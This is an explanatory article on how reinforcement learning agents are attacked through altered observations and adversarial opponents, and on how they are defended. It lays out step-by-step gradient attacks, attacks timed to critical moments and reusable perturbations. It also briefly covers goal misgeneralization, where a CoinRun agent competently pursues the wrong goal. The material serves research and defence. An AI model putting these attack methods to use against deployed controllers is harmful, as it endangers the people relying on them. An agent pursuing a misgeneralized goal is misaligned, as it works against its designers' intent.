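# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to adversarial opponents and perturbations, and the stability of learned values under transfer

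## What does it mean for a trained agent to be robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that play Go, StarCraft and Atari video games at or above the level of strong human players, and engineers are applying it to robots, driving and power grids. An agent usually trains in a simulator or a fixed game, then has to work somewhere a little different, sometimes against people who want it to fail or programs built to make it fail. The agent is robust if it still does its job in these new conditions.

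Many trained agents fail when their environment changes, and the change can be small. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents that had learned to win the video game Pong and made the opposing paddle stand still after it returned the ball. This should make the game easier, but one standard agent's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21.

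The agents had learned to rely on the opposing paddle, which follows the ball up and down in the ordinary game, so its height is almost as good a guide to the ball as the ball itself. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found that an agent which outplayed its opponent could not return the ball at all once they hid that opponent. Maps of the image regions that influenced the agent's choices had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Blüml and colleagues then tested people on altered versions of 15 Atari games, most of them simplified. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the originals, the players did better on 13 of the altered versions than on the originals, while most of the agents' scores dropped sharply. IMPALA, the most robust agent, fell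 only from 9 to 6 in Pong but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, which starts with a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$. A transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to that step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Often the agent receives only an observation $x$ of the state, such as a camera image. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents typically receive the last four frames together.

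The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a|s)$ stands for the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy so as to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 3.7 to the return.

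The value function is the average return that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

A Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same quantity with the first action fixed in advance. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \mid s\,]$$

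Here $r$ is the reward of the next step and $s'$ is the state that follows it. The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the agent's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. In any large problem, the agent has to learn an approximation of these values, called a value estimate, and the network that produces it is called the critic. Most methods train the critic by moving its estimate for one state towards the reward plus its own estimate for the next state. This is efficient, but an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

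### Where the experience comes from

An on-policy method learns from actions that the current policy has just taken, and discards the data once the policy has changed. An off-policy method can also learn from data that some other policy produced: an older version of the agent, a human expert, or a random explorer. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses two classic algorithms to mark the divide. SARSA is on-policy, because it updates its estimate with the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is off-policy, because it updates with the best next action according to its present estimates, whoever chose the real one:

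$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, applies this rule to a neural network. As the agent plays, it saves each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer. To train the network, the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and fits the network to it, much like fitting any predictor to labelled examples, with a slowly updated copy of the network supplying the targets (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). The buffer lets the agent learn from the same experience many times. It also limits what the agent can learn about, because training batches contain only situations stored in the buffer.

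In games, an agent's experience also depends on its opponents. Many of the strongest game-playing agents learn by self-play, against present or past copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. Self-play provides an endless supply of opponents but a narrow range of them, so the agent gets no practice against styles of play that no copy adopts.

### The robust objective

Ordinary training maximises the expected return in the training environment. Robust training adds an adversary:

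$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\phi \in \Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\phi}[\,G\,]$$

Reading the formula from the outside in, we first choose a policy. An adversary who knows that policy then picks the disturbance $\phi$ from the allowed set $\Phi$ that lowers the return most. The return under this disturbance is the policy's worst-case return, and the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return. The return without any attack is the nominal return.

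Suppose a delivery agent can take one of two routes. Route A earns 10 on a normal day and nothing when something disturbs it. Route B earns 7 on a normal day and 6 when disturbed.

| | Normal day | Disturbed day | Average, 10% disturbed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Route B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |

An agent trained to maximise average return chooses A, which is correct if disturbances really do strike at random one day in ten. B is the better choice under the max-min objective. Each choice is right for its own objective, but B returns 2.1 less a day than A for as long as no one attacks.

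Which policy is robust depends on how large a set $\Phi$ the designer allows. If the adversary may disturb at most 20% of days, A still earns 8 in the worst case against B's 6.8, so A is the robust choice. The two routes break even when disturbances reach one day in three, and B is better beyond that. The set can also be so large that the objective no longer distinguishes a good policy from a bad one. For example, an adversary who could close both routes every day would hold the return at zero whatever the agent did. Schott and colleagues warn that with an extremely large set, training drifts towards a policy that picks every action with equal probability.

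Solving the problem exactly is hard even when the set is sensible. *ADARL* (2025), a paper on robust training under uncertain dynamics, notes that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. The classical workaround, which Schott and colleagues trace to work from 2005, lets the adversary choose separately for every state-action pair. The Bellman equation then still holds, with a minimum inside it, and a computer can solve it step by step for small problems. However, the policy becomes more cautious, because it must guard against combinations of bad outcomes that could never occur together.

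With neural networks, designers mostly resort to approximations. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes two families. One simplifies the worst-case formulation and often sacrifices nominal return for conservative guarantees. The other trains a second agent as the adversary. This scales better, but training is often unstable, and the resulting robustness can be narrow and come without a guarantee. Most methods in this field have one of these two weaknesses.

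### What an adversary may change

A threat model specifies what the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the victim, which is the agent under attack. An agent that is robust under one threat model can fail badly under another, so a claim of robustness is not very informative unless it specifies the threat model.

The adversary may alter the victim's observations, for example by slightly changing the camera image that reaches a driving policy while the road itself stays the same. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$, which means that the altered observation $x'$ may differ from the true observation $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Schott and colleagues point out that such an attack harms the victim only if it changes the victim's action, because otherwise the episode continues exactly as before.

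The adversary may instead interfere with the agent's actions, for example by making the wheels turn slightly more than the policy specified. It may also change the dynamics, the rules that determine how one state leads to the next, for example by altering the grip of the road, the weight of the load, or the speed of the surrounding cars. Either kind of disturbance changes the actual state of the world, so even a single one affects everything that follows.

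In a game or on a shared road network, an agent also faces opponents. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to find legal moves that a particular victim handles badly, without tampering with the victim or the environment. Such opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs. Finally, the whole setting may change at once, as when a robot moves from a simulator to a warehouse or a game's levels follow a new layout.

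### Chosen harm, noise and ordinary change

Random noise, distribution shift and attacks can all alter the same things, but they differ in what determines the alteration. Noise does not depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a delivery agent takes route A on half its days and route B on the other half, and bad weather disrupts one day in ten at random. The agent earns 7.95 a day on average. A saboteur who is also limited to one day in ten, but who knows the schedule and strikes only on route A days, lowers the average to 7.5. The saboteur causes a larger loss by choosing which days to disrupt, since the number of disruptions and the damage each can do to a given route are the same.

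The gap between random noise and an attack of the same size can grow much wider when the adversary has more inputs to change. A typical Atari agent receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The effects of random changes to these numbers mostly cancel out, but an adversary who knows the network can change every number in the direction that does the most harm. Testing an agent with random noise may therefore reveal little about how it would handle an attack of the same size. Similarly, Schott and colleagues judge that adding noise to an agent's rewards or actions during training helps against mild uncertainty but does not usually prepare it for specific attacks or abrupt changes in dynamics.

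Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets afterwards. It can arise unintentionally, as when a simulator gets the friction slightly wrong and the real floor differs from the simulated one regardless of the robot's policy. Such a shift may miss an agent's weak points entirely, or it may hit one by accident. The motionless Pong paddle falls between an unintended shift and an optimised attack. Blüml and colleagues chose it by hand to expose a shortcut they already suspected, but they did not tune it against any one agent, and an optimised opponent might well have found a worse weakness.

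Max-min training can be relied on to prepare an agent for distribution shift only if the new setting lies inside the set $\Phi$. It is sometimes offered as a general remedy because an agent that can handle the worst case should also handle anything milder, but the worst case is chosen from $\Phi$. For example, an agent trained to withstand every small change to its camera image may still fail on ice if its training did not include icy surfaces.

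### Exploitability

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory supplies a precise measure of how far a policy falls short of the worst-case ideal. In such games there is normally a pair of policies, a Nash equilibrium, from which neither player can profit by deviating alone. A player who follows an equilibrium policy is sure of at least a certain average result, the value of the game, whatever the other side does. A best response is the policy that does best against one particular opponent. Following *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020), one player's share of the exploitability is

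$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi, \pi')$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game to that player and $v(\pi,\pi')$ is the player's average result with policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\pi'$. It is the amount the player loses, relative to equilibrium, when the opponent plays a best response. The second term is the robust objective again, with all possible opponents as the set of disturbances.

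In rock-paper-scissors, for example, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing each move a third of the time guarantees an average score of 0, which is the value of the game. A player who chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time loses an average of 0.25 a game to an opponent who always plays paper, and a player who always chooses rock loses 1. Yet the player who always chooses rock beats anyone who always chooses scissors, and would rank first in a tournament full of such opponents.

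This is why high scores against familiar opponents are weak evidence of robustness. Ding observes that, outside poker, much of the celebrated work on games measured success against fixed agents, average humans, or experts over a few matches, so it is unclear how the resulting policies would do against someone who studied them. Measuring exploitability would address this, but it can't be done exactly in a large game, because finding the true best response means working through every line of play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead use search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. Their method learned to exploit even an agent built on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games. A win by such an exploiter proves that the agent has a weakness, but a loss doesn't show that the agent is robust, since the exploiter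 may have been too weak or stopped too soon.

### Two meanings of "learned values"

An agent's "learned values" can mean its value estimates, which are the critic's predictions of future reward, or its goal, which is what the agent pursues in practice and may differ from the reward it was trained on. One may survive a move to a new setting even if the other does not.

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. If someone cuts the reward to 5 after training, the agent's value estimates are about twice as high as they should be everywhere, but it still has the same goal and heads for the coin. If the coin was always at the right-hand end during training and someone then moves it, the agent may run straight past it to the end of the level, which is an instance of goal misgeneralization. This could happen even if the critic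 correctly predicted that the run would earn nothing, because in the common actor-critic design the critic only makes predictions, and the actor, a separate network that chooses the actions, doesn't use them after training.

An agent's policy and critic can learn different objectives. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always beside the end wall, then made the wall permeable. The critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. If the policy had aimed for the same positions, the agent would have stopped there, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Neither network had learned to track the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that such a mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

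In a DQN, behaviour depends more closely on the value estimates, since the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. But only the order of the estimates affects what it does. If they are all wrong by the same amount, its behaviour doesn't change, while a small error that swaps the top two actions can lead it to a different state.

An agent may earn a low return in a new setting for different reasons. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes an agent that acts incompetently there from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The Pong agents mostly missed the ball, which looks more like incompetence. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because an agent with the wrong goal may do more harm as its skills improve.

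## How do small changes to an agent's observations make it fail?

An attacker who can alter the 28,224 pixel values that an Atari agent's network receives can change what the agent does without changing the game itself. Very small alterations are often enough if the attacker chooses them well.

### The gradient attack

The simplest method comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that tiny changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it. A linear function, $g(x) = w^\top x$, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows how this is possible. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$ can increase the output the most by adding $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative one. If all 28,224 weights have size 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the output rises by about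 28. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only about 0.17.

Neural networks are not linear, but many are close to linear over short distances, so the attacker can use a gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $J$ is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from a target $y$. In image recognition, $y$ is the correct label. A game has no correct labels, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assumed that a well-trained agent's top action is the right one and used that as the target. The attacker then repeats the same routine at every time step:

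1. Intercept the observation and run the network on it to find the top action.
2. Compute how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pass the altered frames to the agent, which chooses its action from them.

A tiny change to a DQN's input rarely alters which action has the highest Q-value, so the gradient needed for the attack is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the Q-values into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

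The iterated form, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big[x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big], \qquad x^0 = x$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, so the attack still works where FGSM's linear approximation is inaccurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ran ten such steps with $\epsilon = 1/255$, one brightness level in an 8-bit image. A standard DQN's score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible score in both games.

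### The first experiments, and transfer to other networks

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play four Atari games, using DQN and two on-policy algorithms, TRPO and A3C, and then attacked them. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases, and DQN agents tended to suffer most. A change of 0.001 disappears when a computer rounds the image to 8 bits, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software. Larger changes to only a few pixels did even more damage for the same total budget. In one Pong frame, the most effective change of this kind added a fake ball below the real one.

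Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared FGSM with random noise in Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected their agent, while FGSM made it fail with far smaller perturbations.

An attacker who can't read the victim's network can train a substitute, compute perturbations for it, and try them on the victim. Huang and colleagues found that this was less effective than using the victim's own network, especially if the substitute came from a different training algorithm, but it still lowered returns considerably in most games. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) drew 100 observations from the replay buffer of a DQN that played a Python version of Pong, and computed perturbations to change its actions. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second DQN.

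That figure probably overstates how well such attacks would work against an unfamiliar agent, because the second network had a similar design and had learned from the same stored experience. It also measures effects on single observations, not lost games. In later tests on simulated robots, transfer varied greatly and could be much stronger in one direction than the other. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), 98% of the adversarial states for one controller of a hopping robot also worked against a second controller, but only 13% of the second controller's worked against the first.

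### Acting on a false state

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper formalized this kind of attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary shows the agent a perturbed copy $\hat{s}$ of the true state $s$. The copy must come from an allowed set $B(s)$, usually all states within $\epsilon$ of $s$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the environment computes the reward and next state from $s$. Similarly, a car with a faulty GPS reading plans its turn from the reported position but makes the turn from its actual position.

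For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value of each state satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The action probabilities depend on the false state $\hat{s}$, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state $s$.

This equation also describes a reinforcement learning problem for the attacker. The attacker's state is $s$, its action is the choice of $\hat{s}$, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The best policy for this problem is the strongest possible attack, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for that attack. Researchers still test agents this way. For example, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning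 against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes a defended agent and trains a DQN to attack it.

An attacker can do more damage by learning because each wrong action changes the state from which the agent acts next. Suppose an attacker can make a delivery robot misread a sign at a junction. If the robot turns left, it loses 2 units of reward on a detour and is then out of danger. If it turns right, it loses only 1 but must drive along a canal, where a second misreading would lose it another 10. An attacker who considers only the immediate loss sends the robot left, while one who plans ahead sends it right and attacks again, for a total loss of 11. FGSM doesn't compare these losses, since it only pushes the agent away from its top action.

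An agent can fail this way even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid and let an adversary shift the agent's observed position by one square. The agent reached its target easily without the attack but repeatedly ran into a trap under attack. Even an optimal policy can therefore be fragile if it assumes that every observation is correct.

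The 2020 paper also proved an upper limit on the damage. If $D$ is the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that the attack can cause in any state, measured as total variation distance, the loss in value is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. No two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ at that discount, so the guarantee is informative only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about 1%. Above that, the theorem doesn't rule out total failure.

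### Three attackers that learn

**Robust Sarsa**, from the 2020 paper, learns a critic for the frozen victim and uses it to find harmful actions. It needs recordings of the victim's play, including rewards, and gradients from the victim's policy network, but not the critic from the victim's own training. That critic may be inaccurate, or may change so sharply between neighbouring actions that its gradient points in a useless direction. Robust Sarsa therefore trains a new one with a two-part loss:

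$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first part fits the Q-values to the victim's experience, and the second penalises large differences in Q-value between similar actions. The attacker then adjusts the observation over several gradient steps to lower $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, the predicted return of taking the action triggered by the false observation in the true state. This can beat a single-step attack because it searches for an action with a low predicted return, whereas FGSM accepts any action other than the top one. However, the critic's predictions assume no further attacks, so Robust Sarsa would send the delivery robot left.

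**SA-RL**, the attack from the 2021 paper, uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a second network to minimise the victim's return. This network takes in the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker clips to the budget. The attacker needs no gradients or other access to the victim's internals, only the ability to run the victim many times, alter its observations and record its rewards. Unlike a gradient attack, SA-RL can plan over the whole episode. But it has to learn how much to change each number in the observation, which is manageable for a robot with 11 sensor readings and very hard for an Atari screen.

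**PA-AD** (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*) splits the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's behaviour at each step, for example towards a particular wrong action. The actor, which doesn't learn, uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that achieves this. Because the director chooses among perhaps 18 actions instead of thousands of pixel values, it can plan ahead and still learn quickly. However, the attacker needs full access to the victim's policy network.

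Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on standard agents controlling four simulated robots. The table shows the agents' average returns. For each robot, every attack had the same budget.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
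| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

Robust Sarsa nearly stopped the Ant agent from moving, while SA-RL made it walk backwards. In Pong, with a perturbation budget of 0.0002, PA-AD cut a DQN's score from 21 to −21. The older gradient attack on the top action lowered it to −10, and SA-RL, trained for as many steps as PA-AD, lowered it only to 20. A learned attack can therefore do worse than a simple gradient attack if it hasn't been trained enough.

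In theory, a perfectly trained PA-AD attacker is the strongest possible attacker, but the training is approximate, and on HalfCheetah SA-RL lowered the agent's return more. The true worst-case return may therefore be lower than the return under any of these attacks, so testers usually run several attacks and report the lowest result.

### Why a few moments can be enough

In much of a game, the agent's next action makes little difference. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate this with Pong. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the score, but one at step 84, with the ball close, made the agent miss. To find such moments, they measured the gap between the agent's most and least likely actions:

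$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

They attacked only when this gap exceeded a threshold, and pushed the agent towards its least likely action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. Kos and Song used the agent's value estimate instead, and attacked when it was high because the agent was then close to scoring. About 120 perturbations per episode timed this way did far more harm than 125 at regular intervals. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning (2020)* reports an attack that needed only one or two steps.

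The gap $c(s)$ measures the agent's confidence, which is an imperfect guide to how much the choice of action affects the return, since a network can strongly favour one action when all of them would do equally well. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measure this effect more directly by learning in which states a random action would lower the victim's return most. They use those states to train hostile opponents.

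An attacker may also have a goal other than lowering the agent's score. Lin and colleagues planned sequences of perturbations to lure agents into chosen states up to 40 steps ahead, and succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to steer robots towards behaviour that people chose by comparing examples. The agent's return may not reveal this kind of harm. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), larger perturbations raised a simulated drone's penalty for safety violations from 9 to 256, while its return rose from 829 to 964.

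### One perturbation for many games

An attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for every frame. Kos and Song recomputed the perturbation only every tenth frame, reused it in between, and did just as much damage. Attackers can also prepare a single perturbation in advance. *CIVA* (2026) describes fitting one to stored ordinary observations, using the same sign-and-project steps as PGD, and then adding it to every frame.

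Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether such a perturbation would still work in a different game. Korkmaz trained agents on six Atari games, computed a small perturbation that would change one agent's action in a random frame of its game, and then added that perturbation to every frame of another game, played by another agent. As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same overall size. The table shows the damage for two ways of computing the perturbation, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score the agent would get by always choosing the worst action.

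| Game under attack | Random noise | From another game, elastic-net method | From another game, Carlini–Wagner method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Korkmaz concludes that agents in different games come to rely on similar fragile features of their input. The elastic-net results support this, but the Carlini–Wagner perturbations did no more harm than noise in three of the six games, so the effect depends heavily on how the attacker computes the direction. Part of the damage may also come simply from a constant push towards one action, which could do harm in many games whatever features the networks share. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that changed under attack became the same action, and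 the agent got stuck. All the agents came from one family of algorithms and played games from the same console, so the experiment doesn't show that perturbations would carry over between, for example, a game and a robot.

Korkmaz's follow-up, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), tested image changes that an attacker can choose without consulting any policy. These did about as much damage as the best computed perturbations, and the altered images were closer to the originals on a measure of perceptual similarity. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), even agents trained specifically to resist small perturbations remained vulnerable to them.

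A limit on how much each pixel may change thus excludes some changes that a person would barely notice, and attackers have begun to use them. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the best defences can now weaken attacks within the usual limit, even a large one, and looks for harmful images outside it.

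## Which training methods protect an agent against altered observations?

There are two main ways to make an agent less vulnerable to altered observations. One is to attack the agent during training, so that it learns from episodes in which some observations are false. The other is to train on ordinary episodes but add a robustness penalty to the loss. Researchers often combine them.

### Training against an attacker

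The simplest version of adversarial training alters an agent's observations with a fixed gradient attack while the agent learns. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) note that this works against attacks the agent has already seen but often fails against new ones, and can make training unstable.

Alternate training, or ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper, uses an attacker that learns as well:

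1. Freeze the agent and train the attacker, by reinforcement learning, to lower the agent's return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on episodes in which the attacker alters its observations.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

The agent then faces attackers that plan ahead, so it can learn to avoid places where a false observation would do serious harm, such as the road along the canal in the delivery example. SA-ATLA uses the SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA uses PA-AD.

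The attacker needs its own experience, which roughly doubles the training required. The agent may also adapt too closely to one opponent. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that a Walker robot trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg. The robot kept a high return under attack, but they suspect that it had overfitted to its attacker.

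Alternate training did poorly in a recent comparison. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with each method for 2 million steps in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, then tested them against thousands of learned attackers. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, attacks reduced the returns of two agents trained this way, SA-ATLA from 5,401 to 343 and PA-ATLA from 4,294 to 1,934.

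The short training probably explains part of this. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained an ATLA agent for 10 million steps with an added robustness penalty. Its return on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack was 3,504, higher than that of any other agent they trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

### How strong should the training attacks be?

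Agents learn little from training attacks that are too weak, but attacks that are too strong may make the task impossible, leaving the agent with no reward to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover even when an attacker hides almost everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. If there is a detour, strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only way across, the attacks there have to be mild.

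No single perturbation budget suits both places, so Schott and colleagues adjust the strength at every step. They call an attack $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent that had fully adapted to it could still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Here $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is the best achievable return from the current state and action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable return under the strongest allowed attack. If $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is 100, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must still allow a return of 68.

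A neural network can't supply these ideal values, so the method approximates them. It trains a critic that takes the size of the perturbation as an extra input and predicts the return of a slightly outdated copy of the agent. At each step, the method checks 40 sizes to find the largest one that meets the condition, then draws the actual size at random, mostly from below that limit.

In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained with perturbations of one size were robust mainly to that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but an agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better at every attack strength and without an attack. These results support varying the strength of training attacks, but they come from one robot, with three training runs per setting.

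### Bounding what an attack can do to the network

Penalty methods require an estimate of how far an attack could move the network's output. A search for attacks may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation instead computes limits that the output can't exceed under any allowed perturbation.

In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the computer passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, its inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. The neuron's normal output is 0.8. Its lowest possible output is 0.5, when $x_1$ falls and $x_2$ rises, and its highest is 1.1. These limits become the input range for the next layer, and so on until the computer has limits on the probability of each action:

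$$\underline{\pi}(a|s) \le \pi(a|\hat{s}) \le \overline{\pi}(a|s) \quad \text{for every } \hat{s} \in B(s)$$

The limits always hold but may be much too wide. If the next layer subtracts one neuron from another and both compute $2x_1 - x_2$, the true result is always 0. Interval bound propagation treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. CROWN, a tighter method, bounds each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, so it can cancel shared terms. According to Liang and colleagues, efficient relaxation methods take only a constant factor more computation than running the network once.

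### Three robustness penalties

Penalty methods all minimise a loss of the same form:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{robust}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

**SA-Reg**, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, penalises the largest change in the action probabilities that an attacker could cause:

$$L_{\text{SA}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)\Big]$$

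Here $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty makes the policy smoother, but it ignores the consequences of a changed action. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A smooth policy may still take the route near the bomb, where a small error could be fatal.

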